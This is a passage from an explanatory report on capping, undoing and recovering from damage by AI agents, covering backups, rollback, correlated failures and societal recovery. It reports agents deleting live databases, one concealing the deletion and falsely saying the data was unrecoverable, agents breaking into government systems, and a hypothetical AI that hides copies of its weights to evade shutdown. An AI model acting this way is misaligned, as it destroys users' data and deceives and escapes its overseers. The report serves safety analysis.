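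Spending caps work the same way, with money in place of files. The firm needs one cap for all its agents combined, because a thousand agents each allowed to spend $500 a day can together spend $500,000 a day. But one runaway agent can use up a shared cap and stop the others from buying anything.

Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad new version of an agent. The firm gives the new version 1% of the work, watches the results and increases the share in steps. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 bookings a day and the new version corrupts one in 1,000. Released everywhere at once, it would corrupt about 100 bookings on the first day, compared with about one at 1% of the work. At 1%, there is also a 37% chance that it would corrupt none that day, so the firm would see nothing wrong. After three days, the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5%. A slower rollout catches more faults, but customers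 wait longer for any improvement, and faults that take months to appear still get through.

The firm can require a person's approval for steps that nobody can reverse. This limits the damage a single action can do, but it takes up people's attention. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to review, someone spends more than three hours a day on approvals, and a person who has approved 199 harmless requests may not read the next one. Railway's customers can reduce the number of requests by grouping changes and reviewing them together before any take effect. The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, calling for confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person.

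Backups under separate credentials limit the loss of data to whatever changed since the last copy. If the firm makes hourly backups and the agent's key can't delete or overwrite them, it loses at most an hour of bookings. The firm has to pay for storage, and recovery has to wait for someone who holds the other key. Backups don't prevent theft, and each extra copy is another place data can be stolen from.

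### Undoing what an agent has done

Restoring a whole system from a backup also erases any good work done since the backup was made. Undo systems for agents are designed to be more selective. Before each step, software records what the agent is about to change and its current value. At intervals, it also saves a checkpoint, a complete record of the system's state. If the agent goes wrong, a person or a program stops it, finds the last good state and returns the system to it. Stopping the agent promptly matters because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it.

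Anything the agent did outside the system needs a compensating action instead. Suppose the agent books a car, charges the customer's card and emails a confirmation. The firm can't restore the customer's bank account or inbox to an earlier state, but it can send a correction, refund the charge and cancel the booking, working backwards from the most recent step. Database researchers named this pattern a saga in 1987.

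*POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that apply the idea to AI agents. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, logs its agents' actions, and an undo agent reverses them, latest first, if a repair makes the service worse. Its developers reported that it solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud faults, though this measures the whole system and not the undo step alone. *POLAR* argues that people can check the undo path in such systems only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the path doesn't work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about Planarian, a system that records compensating actions for remote changes, which helps only where those actions exist and succeed.

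Other designs are meant to get the agent back to useful work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its surroundings together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request a rollback, for example when its recent actions repeat without progress. The tool can't help if the agent doesn't recognise its mistake.

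Restoring an agent can cause new harm. Suppose the agent pays a supplier and then crashes. The software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, so it has no record of paying. It pays again under a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate transaction. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found none that guaranteed an outside action would happen exactly once. It proposes a log of outside effects that the system checks after a restoration before repeating anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this works only for effects that someone has identified as irreversible.

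Few AI agent systems have ways to undo damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Ways to undo outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

Saving earlier states doesn't have to be slow or take much storage. Neon supplies databases for apps on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, and lets users look at a past state without making a full copy of the data. But it typically keeps the history for no more than seven days, so someone has to notice the damage within a week.

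### What nobody can undo

If an agent leaks a password, the firm can change it, but it can't make a customer's leaked medical history private again. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment that is still in transit. Once the recipient has withdrawn the money and disappeared, the firm has to absorb the loss. If an agent that controls a machine injures someone, the victim may receive compensation and still never recover.

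Deletions belong on this list when there is no good copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television, destroying months of work.

A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. If payments are held for 24 hours, a person can cancel a mistaken one, as with Railway's delayed deletions. But every legitimate payment then arrives a day late, and the delay helps only if someone checks the queue. Delays are harder to use against leaks. A firm could hold all outgoing messages for a day, but an agent that answers customers' questions would then be of little use to customers.

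### Four incidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr, the software community Lemkin founded, says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It also says the app used a single database for development and live data, so the agent had access to the live records while doing its ordinary work. Keeping the development environment separate from the live data would have prevented the loss.

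According to SaaStr, the agent's messages at first concealed the deletion and then wrongly claimed the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it by hand. Replit has since separated the development and live databases, and according to its documentation, the agent cannot modify the live one. But when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to the live database. A careless deletion could therefore still reach live data if the user doesn't check the changes before publishing.

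The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment. Leib reports that it ran into a mismatched credential and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. This destroyed the live database and the backups on the same volume in about nine seconds, too fast for a person to interrupt. A key with narrower permissions would have prevented this, and so would a delay before deletion. Railway already delayed deletions, but only when people made them through its website. The agent used an older route for programs, which deleted volumes immediately.

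Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive, but the outage lasted 30 hours. The offsite copies had survived, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Similarly, Lemkin almost missed a possible recovery because the agent had said it couldn't work. In both cases, a restoration procedure that the customer had already tested would have helped more than an extra copy of the data.

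Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

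OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The agency's staff began handling the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. If the agent had altered records, a seven-day history like Neon's would have expired almost seven weeks before OpenAI noticed.

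In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. There was little to restore, and no undo command could take back the non-public data the agent had copied. The boundary that mattered was the agent's connection to the open internet. OpenAI could have limited the agent to approved sites or saved copies of public pages, though this would have made it a worse researcher. It could also have stopped the run at the first failed attempt to get non-public data.

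The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in its own tests and found it sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge by agents with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the discovery. That hour doesn't include the time before the team noticed. Still, the team caught the problem by monitoring outgoing traffic during the evaluation, whereas OpenAI found its breach by searching old records.

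### Boundaries under attack

In both database deletions, the agent had permission to do the damage. A boundary that specialists have built to keep intruders out is a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than an earlier one that a model had beaten in April, and AISI had not planted any weaknesses in it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11.

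GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of such a streak would be less than 5%. The median run cost $168, so an attacker could also afford many attempts. A firm should therefore not assume that a carefully configured network will contain a model this capable if the model has hours to work and no one tries to stop it.

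The result is much weaker evidence about a company with an active defence. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats from AISI's technical report. The models ran with their safeguards off. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off one set of protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended.

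The absence of defenders matters most, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours. In that time, a team that investigates every alarm within an hour might have many chances to cut off an intruder, but one that checks once a day might have none. The number of chances also depends on how often the models set off an alarm.

The setup error is a caveat about the test, but also evidence about how well boundaries work. AISI built the network with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, yet the network still had an unintended opening. A configuration error also led to the unauthorised access in Anthropic's security tests. Ordinary firms make such mistakes too, so an estimate of how well a boundary works should allow for them.

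Cutting a connection protects a system better than guarding the connection. A model can't break into an unplugged backup drive unless it persuades someone to plug the drive in. Limits of this kind are the most likely to keep working as agents become more capable, but they also reduce the agents' usefulness the most. An agent disconnected from a booking system to prevent damage, for example, can't correct bookings.

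If an agent got past all its operator's limits, someone might have to switch off the machines it was running on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. They would first have to find the right hardware. Even if they then cut the grid supply, on-site backup power might keep the data centre running, as it did in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Even in that case, which suits a shutdown best, this last limit is unreliable.

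### Testing whether a cap will hold

A firm can limit accidental damage to its own records today by making frequent backups that the agent can't reach. It can also limit what its agents spend, if the bank or supplier enforces the limit. It can make leaks less likely, but it can't limit their damage in the same way, because an agent that can read private data and communicate outside the firm can leak that data in one message. If an agent is trying to escape, the AISI result gives little reason to trust a limit that holds only if the agent doesn't find a weakness.

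To show that a cap holds against a more capable agent, the firm would first have to state the cap as a number, for example that no agent can destroy more than an hour of bookings or spend more than $500 a day. Testers would then give the strongest available model the same access as the working agent, turn its safeguards off and instruct it to exceed the limit. They would need an isolated but faithful copy of the firm's systems, including the old software and the configuration errors, with the usual staff on duty. Afterwards they would time a full restore from the backups.

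If 300 such runs ended without a breach, the chance of a breach in any one run would probably be below 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the AISI network, the model use for 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Showing that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs and $5 million. A car-rental firm would not pay that, but an AI company might if a breach could be terminal.

Even a clean result would apply only to the models tested. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the AISI network, so a tester using only that model might have declared the network secure. After the later models succeeded, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

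Testers would learn more by running a series of models, from weak to strong, and measuring how far each one gets. If stronger models get closer to the cap, it depends on the models being weak, and a later model will probably break it. If every model stops at the same point, for instance because no key within its reach can delete the backups, the cap is more likely to hold against the next model.

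## Do backup systems fail together?

Backups that look separate often share a weakness, and then they fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. They are usually still worth having, but their value depends more on what they have in common than on how many there are.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a hospital has three systems that can each handle admissions, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose 10% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a faulty update. That cause occurs on 0.1% of days, so the hospital loses all three systems about once in a thousand days.

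Engineers often estimate common-cause failure this way. If each of n systems fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures come from a shared cause, the chance that all n fail together is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Adding systems shrinks the second term quickly but leaves the first unchanged. The table gives the chance of total failure when p is 1%.

| Number of systems | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
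|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of failures are shared, a fourth system adds almost no protection. The hospital would do better to spend the money finding out what the first three have in common.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The reliability calculations assumed that programmers who worked apart would make different mistakes.

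*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and checked the answers against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

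Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers off. Studying at the same university does not explain the overlap, since in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

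Voting would still have helped. Their counts imply that in a randomly chosen trio, two or more programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, while the average program failed on about 702. The trio would have been about 19 times as reliable as one program, compared with more than 600 times if failures had been independent.

The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and there was only one task, so these ratios may not carry over to other software. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming can work but may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

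Cost used to limit N-version programming, because ten versions of a program cost about ten times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the technique now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all ten versions, they may all contain the same misunderstanding.

### Mistakes that language models share

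*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of errors across language models, found that they often make the same ones. It used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in the smaller set, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger set, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

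Pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for a common maker and, where they knew it, a common architecture. Buying from a different company helped only slightly, since having the same maker raised agreement on errors by about two percentage points in the set of 71 models. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

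Part of this overlap may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a baseline. If the official answer is mistaken, two good models that agree on the right one will both be marked wrong. This affects strong models most because they make few other errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's habits in choosing options. It still found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions, and at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

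Shared errors greatly weaken a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. In this test, however, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

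A firm that uses one model to check another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Their third dataset had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation based on these ratings, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a model at random from the set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error. Still, a person wrongly rejected by one firm was much less likely to get an independent assessment from the next.

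None of these experiments measured serious failures by agents. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether two agents would both delete a database or both obey the same malicious instruction hidden in a web page. But the results are good reason to distrust a safety plan that relies on multiplying two models' error rates.

### When a shared supplier fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had crashed or were about to. These were under 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. A standby server running the same software could not take over, because it crashed too.

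Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again ten days after the update. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The estimate does not cover smaller firms, other countries or patients whose operations were postponed.

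Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had a major outage on 20 October 2025 that began in its backup arrangements. Three copies of a program kept the network addresses of a widely used database service up to date, so the work would continue if one copy failed. One copy ran slowly and installed an old list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists, which left the service with no address. Amazon restored the database service in about three hours, but the knock-on faults took around 15 hours to clear.

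Two AI services built on different models can still go down together if they rent the same cloud. When AWS's northern Virginia region failed, banks, games, messaging apps and the AI search company Perplexity lost service. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems. Customers with working copies in other regions were better placed, though some of AWS's worldwide functions also relied on the failed region. The Downdetector reports don't show how many firms had a backup or managed to switch to it, so it is hard to say how well most customers coped.

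In June 2026 two AI models became unavailable to all their users because of a US government order rather than a technical fault. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, on national security grounds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, though access through other companies' clouds was to come later.

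In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester judged that the withdrawal probably did little harm, because the models were three days old and most businesses had not yet built anything important on them. Anthropic's older models also stayed available. Two months later, spending on Fable 5 still made up only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, according to data from 70,000 firms in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026). These findings suggest that few firms depended on the withdrawn models, but the evidence is indirect. Forrester did not count the firms that lost service or test how well their replacements worked, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a model that thousands of companies relied on disappeared overnight.

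A second supplier might not have helped if the government had applied its reasoning to other models. The order followed a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. When Anthropic repeated the tests, it found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. A rule against models with that ability could therefore have cut off a firm's main model and its backup on the same evening.

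### A weakness in a common standard

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

A shared cryptographic standard can cause an unusually pure form of common-cause failure. Two banks can buy their software from different companies, run it on different clouds and employ different engineers, but if both programs use the same cryptographic method, someone who breaks it can attack both banks. Correct code does not help, because the flaw is in the method itself. A shared standard also has large benefits, since it lets any browser connect securely to any bank and lets experts focus their scrutiny on a few methods.

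The harm is likely to be much smaller than it could have been, because a replacement already exists. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to protect against future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI saw no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods, which gives others some time to switch.

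A replacement protects only the systems that have adopted it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, urges organisations to switch as soon as possible. Old equipment that nobody can update will stay exposed. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

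NIST has tried not to repeat the problem. Its main new standards depend on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It has also approved a signature method based on different mathematics, and in 2025 it chose a method based on error-correcting codes as a backup for its main way of exchanging keys. If someone breaks the lattice methods, engineers will have other methods to build on.

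AI models have no comparable reserve. The leading models are all large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways on overlapping text. A firm that lost confidence in that whole approach could not buy an equally capable system built on a different one, so it would have to fall back on older software or people.

### Losses that strike every client at once

Insurers have to care about shared causes of failure because these can bankrupt them. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $13 million. Now suppose all the firms use one model, which has a 1% yearly chance of causing the same loss at every firm. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer typically pays nothing for decades and then owes $1 billion in a single year.

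The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI supplier's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Requests for permission and optional wording are weak evidence of how many policies actually exclude AI.

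The earlier outages suggest that clients will bear most of the cost in any case. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion in losses it attributed to the CrowdStrike update. Many cyber policies start paying only after an outage has lasted eight hours or more, so a firm that lost access to AWS for three hours might have received nothing. Insurance is poorly suited to failures that hit everyone at once because it works by spreading the cost of unrelated accidents.

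### What separation costs

A firm can use a second AI supplier, but it has to prepare to switch. Forrester recommends listing every task that depends on one particular model and testing the fallback before anyone needs it. Rerouting work to another model takes engineering effort, because models behave differently. Forrester also warns that switching to a foreign supplier may only replace one government's power to cut off access with another's. Gartner, another research firm, advises companies to choose fallbacks based on each task's risk and not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its older models.

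The backup least likely to share an AI system's faults is one that doesn't use AI. For example, a hospital can keep staff trained to admit patients on paper, which they can still do if a faulty model update disables the AI system. The hospital has to pay for training and regular practice, and it will work much more slowly during an outage.

Two systems can also catch errors without a vote, by stopping when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two programs worked out the signals and the lights turned red if they disagreed. A company could similarly pause an agent whenever a second model objected. This would catch every error that only one of them made. If the pair behaved like the average pair among Kim and colleagues' 71 models, it would miss about 60% of the errors that both made. This approach also requires a safe way to stop,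 which is possible for a train but not for an aircraft in flight.

A second supplier, like an extra backup copy, is another place data can leak from. If each of two suppliers has a 1% yearly chance of leaking a firm's records, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. The AWS outage showed that the systems that coordinate backups can fail too.

Regulators could also limit concentration, for instance by stopping any one model from handling more than a fifth of a country's loan applications. Suppose fifty lenders share a model that fails badly once in ten years. If they split evenly among five equally reliable models, one of the five will fail every two years on average, and each failure will affect ten lenders. The average number affected per year stays at five, but the failures are smaller and more frequent. This is an improvement if other lenders can take over the work of ten but not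 of fifty. However, lenders would sometimes have to use a model they considered worse.

For terminal failures, this is a bad trade. Backups protect people when all of them must fail before harm occurs. If any single system could cause the harm, each additional system adds another chance of it. Five independent AIs that each had a 1% chance of permanently taking control would together create a risk of about 4.9%. Diversity lowers that risk only if the other AIs can restrain the one that goes wrong. They might instead fail with it, as in Carlsmith's case of a war that prompts many AIs to seize power at once.

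### How to measure independence

Buying two systems from different vendors is no evidence that they will fail separately. The most direct test is to compare how often they fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent, but this takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that three systems all fail together less than once in a million tasks, a firm would need about three million tasks without a joint failure.

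Starting from known failures takes much less work. Suppose the main model and its backup each get 1% of tasks wrong. The firm runs the main model on about 100,000 tasks to collect 1,000 that it gets wrong, then gives those 1,000 to the backup. If the two models' failures are independent, the backup will fail on about 10. If 10% of their failures have a shared cause, it will fail on about 108.

Why two models fail together doesn't matter to a firm that only wants to know whether its backup will work, but someone deciding whether to change suppliers needs to know whether the models are alike or the tasks are just hard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a measure for this. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and compares how often both give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from how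 often each model errs and how often other models agree on the same question. Agreement well above the expected rate suggests that the two models have something particular in common.

Tests on ordinary tasks would not have revealed the causes of the three outages. To find causes like those, a firm has to switch off its main model for a day, then its usual cloud region, then the login service that staff need to reach the backup. It should measure what share of the work continues and for how long. It should also try every successful attack on the main model, unchanged, on the backup.

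Such drills can find only the shared causes that someone thinks to try, and the weaknesses in cryptography went unnoticed through years of ordinary use. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concluded that, for the most demanding systems, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a single test system would need more than 100,000 years to run that long.

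## Can society recover before the next failure?

A company with good backups can usually recover from an AI agent's mistake within hours or days. Nobody has shown that a society could recover from an AI that had spread through its networks in time for the next serious failure. The published exercises for such a crisis have been tabletop discussions.

### The four stages of recovery

To recover, people have to detect the failure, stop it, remove its cause and restore what it damaged. The recovery time, written r, runs from the start of the failure to the end of restoration, so it includes any time before anyone notices the failure.

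The slowest stage varies from one failure to another. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within hours, but repairing the crashed computers took days. Withdrawing the update in half the time would barely have shortened the recovery, though fewer computers would have crashed. In the Medicare breach, the slowest stage was detection.

Removing the cause is the easiest stage to skip. If a hospital restores its records while an intruder still has a working password, it may lose them again the same night.

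### When failures overlap

Suppose serious failures arrive at random, two a year on average, and society takes a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to recover from each. It can cope with two at once, but a third within one recovery period is fatal.

Any failure could be the first of three. During its recovery period, an average of λr more failures arrive, which here is 0.2. The chance that at least two arrive is roughly (λr)²/2, or 2%. Since λ failures a year could each start such a run, the yearly risk is roughly

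λ(λr)²/2

or 4%. The exact figure is nearer 3.5%, because the approximation works best when λr is very small.

| Change | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% |
| Halve the recovery time | 1% | 37% |
| Halve the frequency | 0.5% | 61% |
| Halve the severity | 0.0005% | 99.95% |

Halving the frequency helps more than halving the recovery time because the formula multiplies by λ three times and by r only twice. Halving the severity helps far more than either, as it did in the ruin formula. Six half-sized failures would have to arrive within five weeks to do the damage of three full-sized ones, and the risk would become λ(λr)⁵/120. The gain depends on exactly how much society can absorb. If its limit were 2.4 full-sized failures, five half-sized failures would exceed it, and the risk would be about 0.013%.

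The formula treats all failures as equally large, so it doesn't account for a single enormous one. It also assumes each repair takes as long as it would alone, although two damaged systems may need the same technicians.

The assumption that failures arrive independently matters even more. Suppose that once every 20 years, on average, a shared cause sets off three extra failures on the same day. This raises the average from 2 failures a year to 2.15, but it adds five percentage points to the yearly risk, more than doubling it. Faster recovery would not help, because all three failures arrive before anyone can repair anything. Making failures milder would still help, unless the shared cause set off six of them.

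### How fast attacks are arriving

The nearest available figures for how often failures occur are for cyberattacks, only some of which involve AI. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counted companies' reports of personal data leaked through unauthorised access. It received 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the whole previous financial year.

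According to *Double Trouble* (2026), attackers used AI tools in many of these cases, but the exact number is unknown. The count leaves out banks, telecoms companies and government bodies, and it can include the same event twice because a company and its data contractor may both report it. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that this double counting matters more than it used to. If one break-in at a contractor exposes fifty clients, the reports look like fifty failures but have a single cause, and all fifty clients need help in the same week.

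The Japanese figures are also weak evidence that investigators are falling behind. The share of first reports in which companies could not say how many people a leak had affected rose from 3% in April (5 of 166) to 24% in October (197 of 830). Overstretched investigators could explain the rise, but so could a change in attackers' methods.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). That phrase is too vague to give an arrival rate. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. For attacks like these, prevention may still be the cheapest way to keep failures from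 overlapping.

Most data leaks are far too small to count as serious failures in the formula, but the Japanese figures show how quickly an arrival rate can change. Under the formula, if serious failures became five times as frequent, the risk would rise 125-fold. With the same repair crews and reserves, a society's risk would go from 0.01% a year to more than 1%.

### Automatic stops for accidents, deliberate ones for adversaries

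Cybersecurity experts quoted in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* warned that slow decisions inside Japanese organisations were letting damage spread. Organisations can respond faster by deciding in advance what to do and letting a machine carry it out. Under Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework, this is right for accidents but usually wrong for an AI that is trying to resist. The framework's response measures cover only cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly", not those where it would be "impossible".

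Accidents come from systems that interact too quickly or depend on one another too closely. For example, purchasing agents at several companies might keep outbidding one another for electricity until there was a shortage. The bidding stops when someone disconnects the agents. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit-breakers, which disconnect systems automatically at a set threshold and are quick to reset. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

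An adversarial AI would adapt to a fixed threshold, perhaps by staying just below it. For this case, the framework calls for graduated measures, each needing more senior approval than the last. Officials would start by isolating systems within a single data centre, and could then shut down parts of a cloud or a national network. As a last resort, they could cut off power and industrial production. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the danger was over. They should take a step only when the AI is doing roughly as much damage as the step itself would.

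Stopping such an AI does not remove it. In one of the framework's examples, the AI has hidden copies of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that people are relaxing their controls. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off or replace the hardware, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

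This is why the framework emphasizes surviving the shutdown. Suppose a country can feed itself for ten days with its networks down, but engineers need thirty days to find every hidden copy. Its leaders would have to reconnect the networks twenty days before the search was finished. Larger food stocks and independent power for hospitals would give the engineers more time, but would not speed up the search.

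The framework's main gap is that it leaves detection and verification out of scope. Officials have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose between the two responses. Gruetzemacher acknowledges the gap and says the framework needs considerable further work before anyone could use it.

### Lessons from trading halts

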